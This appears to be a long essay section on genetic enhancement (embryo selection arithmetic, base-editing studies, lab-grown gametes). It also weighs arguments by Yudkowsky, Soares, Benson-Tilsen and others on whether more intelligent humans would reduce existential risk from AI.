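Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics, says that nobody can stop this research and that a ban would only drive it underground. Smith answers that people have set effective rules for atomic energy and are already discussing rules for AI, so they could regulate gene editing too if they had the will.

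His comparison creates a problem for people who want to restrict only AI. If governments could track every data centre for decades, they could presumably also inspect fertility clinics. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot defend enhancement by saying that it is inevitable, and have to argue that it is harmless enough or useful enough to permit. The comparison does not show that heritable editing deserves a ban, however. The rules on atomic energy allow power stations and hospital scanners, and rules modelled on them might allow some kinds of editing too.

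### Whether equity objections apply equally to AI

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane intended their argument to cover any powerful innovation, and one of their examples is unequal access to computers. They worry that some people will be unable to take part in the most important kinds of work and that others will gain unjust political power.

The worry about unequal access applies more strongly to genetic enhancement than to AI. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, often for free, and a person who has never tried one can start tomorrow. Someone whose parents could not afford a genetic edit can't catch up in the same way.

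Unjust power is a bigger danger with AI than with genetic enhancement. Many clinics can offer embryo selection, and doing so gives none of them power over people who do not use it. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they could keep the best ones for themselves or for favoured customers. If AI systems did most of the work, the companies that owned them would collect much of the income that now goes to wages, and workers could no longer win concessions by threatening to strike. AI could also shift power faster, because an enhanced child takes about 20 years to start work, while a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day.

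Even Sparrow's argument has a counterpart for AI. An AI system that could do an employee's whole job, and improved every few months, might make workers of every age obsolete, including the enhanced ones. It would be odd for someone who puts equity first to ban embryo selection for IQ and leave AI unrestricted.

That does not mean equity requires a halt to AI. A government can tax the profits, break up a monopoly or pay for public access after the inequality appears, as long as the companies have not become too powerful to regulate. These remedies concern who owns AI and who benefits from it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to limit how capable it becomes. Equal ownership of an AI system would satisfy most egalitarians, but it would not remove the risk that the system kills people.

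## How much genetic enhancement can do and how safe it is

Sparrow warns that with genetic enhancement, each generation would make the last one obsolete. This warning assumes that enhancement will soon bring large gains, as does the hope that enhancement could reduce the risk from AI. The gains available today are small, as a formula for embryo selection shows.

### The expected gain from embryo selection

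Suppose that a couple has *n* embryos and implants the one with the highest score for intelligence. On average, the child's IQ will exceed that of a child from a randomly chosen embryo by

gain = *i* × *s* × *a*

- *i* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread, and for IQ it is 15 points.) The best of two draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten is 1.54.
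- *s* is the genetic spread between siblings, or the standard deviation of the part of IQ that comes from their genes.
- *a* is the accuracy of the score within a family, meaning its correlation with that genetic part. A useless score has an accuracy of 0 and a perfect one has an accuracy of 1.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, so its variance is 225. If genetic differences account for half of that, the genetic variance is 112.5. The genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the whole population, because they all draw their genes from the same two parents. That leaves about 56, and *s* is its square root, 7.5 IQ points.

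With ten embryos and a perfect score, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or 11.5 points.

Real scores are much less accurate. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay in an online genetics newsletter, reports that existing polygenic scores for IQ explain 4.9% of the variance. If a score explains 5% of the variance and genes account for 50%, the score captures a tenth of the genetic part. Its correlation with the genetic part is then the square root of 0.1, or 0.316, and selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 3.6 IQ points on average.

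| Number of embryos | Gain with a realistic score | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 24.3 points |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Going from 10 to 100 embryos adds only 2.3 points with a realistic score, while a perfect score would add 7.9 points with no extra embryos.

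Ten embryos is also an optimistic assumption, since many couples get only a few usable ones from a round of IVF. The best-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth, in which case the parents have to use the next one. If each embryo has an even chance of becoming a baby, the expected gain from ten falls from 3.6 points to about 2.7.

An average gain of 3.6 points doesn't predict much about a particular child. Under the same assumptions, the chosen child would be more intelligent than a randomly chosen sibling only about six times in ten, because upbringing, luck and the genes left out of the score matter much more than the genes it includes.

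### How the published estimates compare

The standard estimate comes from *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that selection with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height on average. The formula gives the same figure for IQ if a couple has five embryos and the score explains 4% of the variance. The paper also looked at large families with adult children and found that the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest. Scores predict height much better than they predict intelligence.

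Carl Shulman and Bostrom had published much larger numbers in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They expected a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. Their arithmetic is right, and it matches the last column of the table because they also assumed a spread of 7.5 points between embryos and a score that captures all of it. Nobody has such a score, but Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what selection might achieve once scientists understood the genetics.

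*Science fictions* gives an upper limit of about 6 IQ points for selecting among ten embryos. By the formula, a gain of that size requires a genetic score that explains about 14% of the variance in IQ. The limit is lower than Shulman and Bostrom's because it is based on the best score that the usual kind of study could produce. These studies compare the DNA of large numbers of people and mostly detect common variants. Rare variants could also matter, but researchers need far more data to find them.

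Companies claim larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American company, was telling prospective customers that choosing among ten embryos would add more than six IQ points on average. For that to be true, the company's genetic score would have to be at least as good as the best one that *Science fictions* considers possible. The score might be that good if the company has better data than academic researchers, but a sales claim is weak evidence that it is.

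| Estimate | Average gain in IQ | What it assumes | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 2.5 points | Scores available in 2019 | Peer review, and a later simulation that reached a similar conclusion |
| *Science fictions* | 6 points | The best score that studies of common variants could produce | Uses the same method as Karavani, but without peer review |
| Heliospect Genomics | More than 6 points | The company's own score | None cited in the sales claim |
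| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points | A perfect score | The arithmetic holds, but the score does not exist |

Even an accurate statistic can mislead parents. Turley (2021) describes how advocates invited people to imagine two embryos, one with an education score in the top fifth and one with a score in the bottom fifth. The first would appear about five times as likely to finish college. But siblings' scores tend to be similar, so a couple has less than a 3% chance of having exactly two viable embryos that far apart.

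### Why scores work less well within families and across ancestries

Researchers build a score by looking for variants that are more common in people with more of the trait. Some of those variants have no effect on the person who carries them. For example, parents with certain variants may read more to their children or live near better schools. The children inherit some of the same variants, so part of the score reflects the effect of the reading and the schools rather than of the children's own genes. Two embryos of the same couple would grow up with the same reading and schools, so this part of the score cannot predict which of them will do better.

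Ancestry can cause a similar error. If a variant is common in a region with good schools, it will appear to raise attainment even if it does nothing. Siblings have the same ancestry, so comparing them removes this error, and the score then looks less predictive.

Suppose a genetic score explains 10% of the variance in IQ among unrelated people, but its direct genetic effects explain only 5%. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then raise IQ by 3.6 points on average. A company that tested its score only on unrelated people would predict a gain of 5.2 points, overstating the benefit by about 40%.

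Scores also predict best in populations that resemble the people in the original study, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains. Most variants in a score are markers that lie close to the variant that affects the trait, and people usually inherit the two together. In a population with a different history, the two may be inherited together less often, so the marker predicts less well. Better data from more populations would reduce this problem, but more European data would not.

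*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk reduces disease risk much more than only discarding embryos with a very high risk. But most such estimates describe a best case, and practical difficulties make the real reduction smaller, according to the 2024 review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*.

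*A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published in September 2026, tested breast cancer scores on real families and embryos. It compared the embryo that parents would choose by score with the one that clinicians would choose by appearance. The two typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would noticeably change a child's health. The scores mattered much less when most of the risk came from one strong inherited mutation.

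The physical risks of embryo selection are mainly those of IVF and of removing a few cells for testing. The main danger is that parents pay for a benefit that doesn't appear, or pass over a healthier-looking embryo for one with a slightly better genetic score.

### Genes that affect several traits

A single genetic variant can affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Some variants associated with high IQ are also associated with anorexia, according to a release on Karavani's paper from AFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Parents who select for intelligence might therefore slightly raise their child's risk of an eating disorder without knowing it.

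Parents could also select against anorexia, but each extra aim reduces the gain in the others. If they give equal weight to *k* unrelated traits, the gain in each falls to 1/√*k* of what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. With four traits, the 3.6-point gain in IQ falls to 1.8 points.

The side effects can also be good. A participant in *Black Box Biology*, an online debate about genetic engineering, points out that lowering the risk of diabetes tends to lower the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease too. This is a fair reply to concerns about side effects when the changes are small, as they are in embryo selection. The couple might have had the selected embryo anyway, so its combination of genes is no more unusual than its siblings', but editing offers no such assurance.

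### How embryo editing works

The original version of CRISPR, called CRISPR-Cas9, works as follows:

1. A scientist makes a short piece of RNA that matches the chosen stretch of DNA, and combines it with a cutting protein called Cas9.
2. The RNA leads Cas9 to the matching stretch, where it cuts both strands of the DNA.
3. The cell rejoins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters. This may be enough to disable a gene.
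4. If the scientist wants a particular new sequence, she also supplies a template, which the cell may or may not copy.

Early human embryos are bad at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA. Earlier studies found that up to half of the cells in embryos edited by making such cuts had missing or extra chromosomes, or pieces of them. A chromosome carries hundreds or thousands of genes, so this damage could be far worse than the disease a doctor was trying to prevent.

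Base editing avoids cutting both strands of DNA. The editor nicks one strand and chemically changes a single letter on the other. The kind researchers used in 2026 turns an A into a substance that the cell reads as a G, and the cell then repairs the nicked strand to match. The editor can make only certain letter changes and cannot insert a new gene. It may also change another A nearby, which researchers call a bystander edit.

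Another problem is mosaicism, in which only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit. A fertilised egg copies its DNA before it first divides, so an editor that acts after the copying has to change four copies of the gene instead of two. If it misses one, the two new cells will differ. If it has an 80% chance of changing each copy independently, the chance that it changes all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

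Mosaicism also makes an embryo hard to test. A clinic takes its sample from the outer layer of cells, which becomes the placenta. The sample may carry the edit while the cells that form the baby do not, or vice versa.

### The two base-editing studies of June 2026

In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (2026), Jerabek, Kim and colleagues edited two genes, PCSK9 and HBG, in donated embryos. Disabling PCSK9 lowers cholesterol. Changing HBG can keep a fetal form of haemoglobin active in adults, which eases sickle cell disease. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia led the work, and three authors have posts at Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company. The paper came out on June 1, before peer review, and Egli told Hunt in the summer that a journal had conditionally accepted it.

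Jerabek and colleagues' most convincing evidence is a direct comparison of base editing with Cas9 at the same genes. Cas9 broke chromosomes at the target sites and caused large deletions, and 17 of 48 attempts to copy the target DNA for inspection failed, possibly because the DNA was missing. After base editing, they found no large deletions in samples from 40 embryos, and the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells they examined.

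They also found by accident that the form of the editor matters. None of the 19 embryos injected with RNA instructions for making it got beyond the first few cell divisions, but about a third of those injected with the finished protein reached a late stage. Something about the foreign RNA probably stopped the first group, since the edit itself did not.

Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge published the other study, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature* on June 25. The team disabled a gene called NANOG to find out what it does. They injected the editor into the egg together with the sperm, and 12 of 28 embryos began to form blastocysts, close to the usual rate in IVF. In the embryos that lost the gene completely, the cells that should have become the fetus did not form properly.

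| | Jerabek and colleagues | Bower and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended edit | Present in 65 of 77 cells at PCSK9, on both copies of the gene in 47 | Present in 39 of 46 samples, on both copies in 17 |
| Embryos that became blastocysts | 4 of 12 injected at fertilisation | 12 of 28 |
| Chromosome damage at the target | None in 117 cells | None in 23 samples |
| Uneven editing | 7 of 9 embryos were mosaic at PCSK9 | 22 of 46 samples had the edit on one copy or in only some cells |
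| Edits elsewhere in the DNA | Up to 37% of readings at one site with the HBG guide; below 1% with the PCSK9 guide | 0.15% of readings or less at ten likely sites |
| Bystander edits | None at PCSK9 | In 10 of 12 blastocysts, without changing the protein |

How much the editor changed the wrong parts of the DNA depended heavily on the guide RNA. The HBG guide led the editor to 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and at the worst one the editor was almost as active as at the right site. The PCSK9 guide was much more precise. A clinic could test guides in advance and reject the bad ones, but it would have to do that for every gene it wanted to change.

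Jerabek and colleagues think mosaicism might be avoidable if the editor finishes editing about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the egg copies its DNA. They did not have enough data to test this. Bower and colleagues injected their editor at fertilisation and still got uneven results, so timing alone may not be enough.

The absence of chromosome damage is good news, but the samples are small. If 117 independent cells show no damage, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and for 23 samples it could be as high as about 12%. The uncertainty is greater than these figures because many of the cells came from the same embryos.

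Neither team implanted an embryo or observed one beyond about six days after fertilisation, so they have no evidence about pregnancy, birth or childhood. The Science Media Centre, which collects experts' comments for journalists, quoted one expert as saying that the NANOG study "does not demonstrate that embryo editing is safe for clinical use". The Hastings Center's *Off Target* makes a similar criticism of news stories that praised the Columbia preprint's "startling precision".

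Other scientists see progress. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos a "non-starter", but that she now thinks it might become possible for treating disease. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London is more worried about the companies. He told NPR that Origin Genomics is "giving people false hope".

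Further laboratory work can't answer every question. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, points out that nobody can test a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and child. Animal studies would help, but the NANOG experiment also showed that human and mouse embryos respond differently to losing the same gene. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt opposed any clinical use for at least ten years, partly because of mosaicism and unintended changes.

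### Editing many variants at once

Enhancing intelligence by gene editing would require many edits to the same embryo. The best-known estimate of what multiple edits could achieve comes from a model by Visscher and colleagues, which covers diseases and risk factors such as cholesterol.

In the model, changing a single gene, APOE, from its most harmful form to its most protective one cuts the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to 2.9%. Embryo selection on the same gene would cut it to 3.2%, and editing ten variants would bring it below 0.6%. Ten edits would also reduce the risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%, but that of major depression only from 15% to 9%.

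A few diseases respond so strongly to editing because rare variants protect against them, and editing could give nearly anyone two copies of these variants. Intelligence appears to have fewer such variants. Visscher and colleagues note that a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. Changing both copies of ten such variants would add at most 3 points, about as much as choosing among ten embryos. A gain of 15 points would take at least 50 variants, and more in practice because an embryo already carries some of the helpful versions.

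The predictions depend on several assumptions that could fail.

- **The variants cause the effect.** If the two most important variants for coronary artery disease turned out to be mere markers, the predicted cut in risk would shrink from 32-fold to less than 10-fold.
- **The effects add up.** Studies estimate each variant's effect in people who have ordinary combinations of genes. Ten or fifty changes at once might interact in ways that nobody has observed.
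- **The environment stays the same.** A variant that protects people today may do less for people who live with different food and medicines.
- **Side effects are small.** Visscher and colleagues say pleiotropy is normal, and that variants with large effects tend to be rare because natural selection has removed them. Inducing a very large change may therefore be harmful.
- **The editor works.** Suppose that it changes each copy of a variant with a probability of 99%, and that a fertilised egg has four copies of each. It would then make ten edits completely in about 67% of embryos, but a hundred edits in only about 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

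The model drew a critical reply in the same journal within days. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) accepts that editing could in theory reduce the risk of common diseases, but argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues concede much of this. They call the technology speculative and say that if their assumptions fail, the benefits would be smaller or editing would do harm. They and their critics disagree mainly about whether such a distant possibility is worth modelling now.

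In the *Black Box Biology* debate, one participant had discussed changing all 237 known variants for diabetes. Another replied that this would take the body outside the normal human range, where a system that regulates blood sugar might break down. Better gene-editing tools would not solve this problem. Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting edits to combinations that occur naturally, so that doctors would give a child only the protection that the healthiest living people have. The same rule would allow some enhancement of intelligence, but not enough to make a child more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

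Editing the cells of adults, who can consent, may make some embryo editing unnecessary. Trials are already testing this approach to lower cholesterol. Intelligence is a harder target because doctors would have to reach a great many brain cells.

### Larger gains from eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory

Selection could do more if parents had more embryos or could repeat the process. In vitro gametogenesis, the growing of eggs and sperm from stem cells, might make both possible. A clinic could turn a skin sample into stem cells and produce hundreds of eggs without surgery or hormone injections. Having more embryos would help only moderately on its own, since choosing the best of a thousand adds about 7.7 points with a realistic score.

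Repeating the process has much greater potential:

1. A laboratory creates embryos from several couples and keeps those with the highest scores.
2. It grows stem cells from those embryos and turns them into eggs and sperm.
3. It combines these to make new embryos, and again keeps the best.
4. After several rounds, a clinic implants an embryo from the last one.

Each round of embryo selection is equivalent to a human generation of selection, but the embryos don't have to grow into adults between rounds. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round might raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. With a realistic polygenic score, five rounds would add at most about 18 points.

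The actual gain would probably be smaller still. In every round, the formation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the parents' DNA, which gradually separates the markers in a score from the variants that affect the trait. Selection also reduces the genetic variation it depends on. Nobody can check a prediction of 65 extra points, because no such group of people has ever existed.

Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but human eggs are harder to make. To become an egg, a cell has to halve its number of chromosomes correctly and reset the chemical marks that control which parent's copy of certain genes is active. An error in either step could cause miscarriage or serious disease. Stem cells also pick up mutations as they grow in a dish, and every extra round gives them more time to do so.

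Repeated selection also conflicts with a common reason for using IVF, which is to have a genetically related child. If a laboratory used only one couple's embryos, it would be crossing siblings, with the usual dangers of inbreeding. If it combined embryos from two couples, each of the four people would contribute about a quarter of the child's genes, and further rounds with new couples would reduce that share. Many parents would presumably prefer a more closely related child, even if the child were slightly less gifted.

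### What is available, demonstrated and conjectural

The methods that promise the most have the least evidence of safety.

| Method | Status at the end of 2026 | Likely gain in IQ | Main medical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among five to ten embryos | Available in the United States | About 3 or 4 points on average at best | Whether selected children are in fact healthier or more intelligent |
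| Changing one or two letters of DNA | Demonstrated in laboratory embryos for about six days | Close to none | Mosaicism, edits at the wrong site, and everything after implantation |
| Changing ten or more variants | A mathematical model for diseases | About 3 points for ten typical variants, and possibly much more for hundreds | Which variants matter, and what else they do |
| Repeated selection with laboratory-grown eggs and sperm | Conjecture in humans, although the first step works in mice | Up to about 18 points for five rounds with today's scores, or 65 with perfect ones | Chromosome errors, accumulated mutations and combinations of genes that nobody has studied |

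## Whether more intelligent people would lower the risk from AI

Repeated embryo selection and editing many genetic variants may never work in people, but some advocates want them mainly because the resulting adults could help reduce the risk from AI. If these advocates are right, genetic enhancement is a protective technology, and the principle of differential technological development would favour speeding it up as well as permitting it. If more intelligent people would instead make AI more dangerous, everyone would be harmed, so even many defenders of parental choice would let the state interfere.

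### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want more intelligent researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but perhaps not by anyone alive today. Their explanation in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, is mostly about judgement. Alchemists believed they were learning to turn lead into gold and lacked the skill to notice they weren't. They argue that an AI researcher's confidence in having solved alignment is similarly poor evidence of success, and that superintelligence would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

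A few scientists need much less correction. Einstein worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would catch themselves rationalising and would expect a plan to work only when it really would.

The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that failed. Chemists moved beyond alchemy by weighing, measuring and repeating one another's experiments, though they were presumably no more intelligent than Newton. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that those methods depend on surviving many failures. That makes good judgement more necessary, but it is not evidence that a higher IQ would provide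 it.

They would rather rely on enhanced humans than on AI to solve alignment, because an AI able to solve it would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and people could not check its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned" because more intelligent people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. The enhanced researchers would also need only enough intelligence to design a safe superintelligence, not to become one.

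A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey of possible techniques, objected that nobody knows how to raise intelligence while keeping values the same, in humans or in machines. This matters little for a gain of a few points, which leaves a person well within the normal range, but it matters more for the gains the plan needs, which would produce people unlike anyone who has ever lived. Even unchanged values could pose a risk, since ordinary human motives include ambition and cruelty.

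Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fear of a power grab is reasonable. They think the danger is manageable if the enhanced people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. These conditions suit adults better than embryos, because nobody can yet see whether an embryo will be kind. An institution could pick the kindest enhanced people once they had grown up, but it would have no control over those it turned away.

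They also concede that they are not experts in biotechnology and find it very uncertain that the plan would work, and they want other approaches tried too. They say enhancement can't run alongside an AI race, because even researchers well past Einstein's level probably could not design a safe superintelligence in six years while companies hurried to build an unsafe one. The plan needs many such researchers and years or decades of work, so governments would have to halt frontier AI first.

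Yudkowsky and Soares would work with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI, including people who oppose enhancement, and argue later about whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized".

### Benson-Tilsen's case for large gains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of the Berkeley Genomics Project, gave a longer defence in November 2025 in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, making people more intelligent by any method, and X-risk for existential risk. He is mainly interested in gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average child into a genius.

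The number of exceptional people depends heavily on the size of the gain. Suppose that IQ follows a bell curve, and that each of the roughly 96,000 American babies born through IVF in a year gained 3.6 points, the average for choosing the best of ten embryos with a realistic score. The number of them with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 130 to about 280. Since about 5,000 American babies a year reach that level anyway, the national total would rise by only about 3%. If the same IVF babies gained 30 points each, about 15,000 of them would reach it.

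If small gains in intelligence across a whole population were enough to lower the risk from AI, there would be much cheaper ways to get them than genetic enhancement. A reader of *New cause area* claimed that one charity, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, raises IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be a fantastic result if true, but that humanity particularly needs more people of very high intelligence, and that the same lead can be removed only once. Another reader thought the world needed more people to carry out existing ideas more than it needed people to invent new ones. Genetic enhancement has a special role in reducing AI risk only if Benson-Tilsen is right that exceptional people matter most.

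### Three arguments that intelligence reduces the risk

Benson-Tilsen first applies the reversal test to existential risk. He says that making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He admits that this is not really a proof.

His first step is doubtful for AI. If everyone became slightly less intelligent, superintelligence would probably arrive later, which is what advocates of a pause want. Fewer people would be able to solve alignment, but someone who thinks researchers are nowhere near a solution would not consider that much of a loss. Someone with both views could consistently say that a small fall in intelligence would make the world safer for now.

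Someone could also pass the test by explaining why the present level of intelligence is a local optimum. In a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen points out that governments and professions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden rise in intelligence might make them less able to control dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord treat the harm from adjusting as a one-off, but that would not be reassuring if people lost control of AI in the meantime.

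His second argument is that abundance would weaken the motive to build superintelligence. AI companies promise cures, cheap energy and longer lives. If millions of human geniuses were already providing these things, fewer people would think it worth risking everyone's life to get them from AI. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. As evidence, he cites the long trend towards better health, more liberty and less war, which he thinks industrial wealth may have caused.

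Jones's model supports part of this, since people in it accept less risk as they grow richer. But industrial wealth also paid for nuclear weapons and AI. An AI company can profit from replacing workers even in a rich country, and a government may want AI because it fears a rival government. Abundance would weaken the public argument for taking the risk more than it would weaken either of those motives.

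The prospect of enhancement could affect the AI race decades before any enhanced child grew up. It might persuade some people that they don't need superintelligence to get the cures they want. But *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that AI researchers might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and that a country might hurry because a rival was enhancing its population and not sharing the technology.

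The third argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that causes havoc takes much less understanding than building one that reliably benefits people. Someone willing to build an unsafe AI can also learn by trial and error, because most failed attempts are harmless until one produces a dangerously capable system. A safe superintelligence has to work the first time, so building it depends more on theory. Greater human intelligence should therefore help efforts to build safe AI more than efforts to build unsafe AI.

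This is the best of the three arguments because it gives a reason to expect intelligence to help one side more than the other. However, it only shows that alignment needs more ideas. Whether enhanced people would supply them depends on what they chose to work on and how much a good idea speeds up each field.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that heads of AI companies would see the danger sooner if they were more intelligent, and that other researchers would find it hard to dismiss warnings about AI from a large group of obviously brilliant people. One reader of the sequel was unconvinced, because millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. The reader concluded that intelligence may do little to improve "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them.

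Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified, so a higher IQ would still greatly help people who have those traits. That is plausible, but it means enhancing intelligence alone might produce many more brilliant people who ignore the problem.

### Whether AI research would benefit more than alignment

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, published no later than March 2026, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he could think of that enhancement might increase the risk. He does not believe all of them, but he says some give him "real pause".

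AI companies already attract many talented young people with money and status, despite years of public warnings, and they could recruit enhanced people just as deliberately.

Extra talent may also help AI research more than it helps alignment research. Researchers soon find out whether a new training method works, others can combine it with their own methods, and many teams can work at once. In alignment, the most important problems may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet. Progress often means learning why an approach cannot work, and newcomers have to absorb those lessons before they can contribute. Alignment also seems to require patience, humility and wisdom, which parents cannot select for by choosing a high predicted IQ.

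Even equal help for both fields could be harmful. Suppose that at present speeds AI researchers need 20 more years to build superintelligence, and alignment researchers need 40 to make it safe. If enhancement immediately doubled the speed of both, they would need 10 and 20 years. Alignment would still come too late, and everyone would have lost ten years. Enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as AI before alignment could win. (The numbers are invented.)

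A ban that completely stopped AI research would change this, because any progress on alignment would shorten how long the ban had to last. In the same example, the ban would have to last 20 years instead of 40.

But enhanced people could also make the ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they cannot easily find a theorist with an ordinary computer who is looking for a way to build powerful AI with much less computing power. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this kind of research is held back mainly by a lack of very difficult ideas, so enhancement would speed it up more than it would speed up large training runs. A country that wanted to use enhancement to solve alignment would therefore need rules on AI research that could withstand unusually clever attempts to evade them.

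Laws might not keep up with AI. Passing a law depends largely on explaining the danger, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds. Most legislators of the next few decades have already been born, so embryo selection cannot make them legislate faster.

Benson-Tilsen had partly answered these objections in his first essay. If society steers its ablest people into dangerous research, he says, that is a serious problem, and solving it will take more brainpower. This is somewhat circular, because the extra brainpower would also go into dangerous research until somebody solved the problem. He also doubts that critics are sincere, because he thinks people who believed that society puts talent to bad use would spend their time trying to fix society. Even if that were true of some critics, it would not answer their argument, and many people who worry about AI are trying to change what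 the companies do.

### Persson and Savulescu's warning

Some of the opposition comes from philosophers who were more concerned with weapons than AI. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give a morally corrupt minority new ways to do catastrophic harm. They thought people should not pursue cognitive enhancement without also pursuing moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. Savulescu does not oppose enhancement in general, as his principle of procreative beneficence shows.

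A tiny minority is enough to cause the problem. Suppose someone invents a weapon that could kill billions, and each person able to build it has a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of using it in any year. If 1,000 people can build it, the chance that somebody uses it is about 0.1% a year. If a million people can, the chance is about 63% a year. Better morals would reduce the number of people willing to use the weapon, but better science increases the number able to build it.

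Persson and Savulescu start from much the same premise as Benson-Tilsen, that it is easier to do harm than good, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion follows depends on whether researchers can already build a given dangerous technology. If they can, more intelligence adds little to the danger and may provide a defence. If the technology is just beyond them, more intelligence may let them build it before it provides a defence.

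AI seems closer to the first case as long as companies are free to build it, because they are making rapid progress with the people they have. A ban would make AI more like the second, since the remaining danger would come from people who evaded it. Cheaper equipment will probably increase the number of people who can make biological weapons much faster than a few extra IQ points would.

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton (2010) argued that Persson and Savulescu had overlooked a benefit of faster science: it could make dramatic moral enhancement possible. If so, holding back cognitive enhancement would also delay the moral enhancement they want. Her reply works only if people develop and accept moral enhancement before the new weapons arrive.

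In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow objects to moral enhancement itself. Savulescu and Persson had imagined a "God machine" that would interfere with a person's mind only when the person chose to do something immoral. Sparrow argues that even this machine could make people unfree, because they would live under somebody else's power. He also thinks any real technology for shaping behaviour would be much more likely to do harm than good. If he is right, people can't rely on moral enhancement to make cognitive enhancement safe, and have to rely on laws, upbringing and control of dangerous materials instead.

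### Whether enhanced people could seize power

Enhanced people might also do harm by gaining too much power, even if none of them wanted to kill anyone. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes a first group of enhanced people who know one another, make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them. They might then convince governments that they, unlike earlier researchers, could build superintelligence safely.

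Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make enhancement available to everyone, so that the majority who oppose reckless risks would also become more capable and could better restrain the few who would take them. He thinks giving enhancement only to good people would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught. Open access conflicts with the hope that a carefully chosen team will solve alignment, because it would give the same advantage to people who wanted to build AI recklessly.

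Open access would also take time. The first children would probably come from families who could pay tens of thousands of dollars, or from countries willing to allow the procedure early. Benson-Tilsen warns that a government prepared to force enhancement on its citizens might also force them to work on AI. By contrast, a few thousand enhanced children scattered among families, schools and countries would be unlikely to act as a group, and other people would have about 20 years to prepare for them.

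### When the enhanced researchers would be ready

A child conceived today with embryo selection will not be an experienced researcher for decades. Von Neumann was doing important mathematics at about 20, but most scientists need longer, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to take years or decades of work after that. The calculation below therefore allows one year for conception and pregnancy, 25 years for growing up and training, and ten years for the research. Allowing 20 years instead of 25 would make the dates five years earlier, and allowing 30 would make them five years later.

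The date of first use is much less certain for the methods that could produce large gains. Benson-Tilsen guesses that scientists could develop such a method in 5 to 10 years if somebody spent $200 million to $1 billion on it, which would mean 2032 to 2037. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed about 50 years, because scientists would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before trying larger changes. If light editing began in 2036, when the ten-year wait that Smith and Hunt proposed would end, scientists could not begin the larger changes until the first generation turned 20 in 2057.

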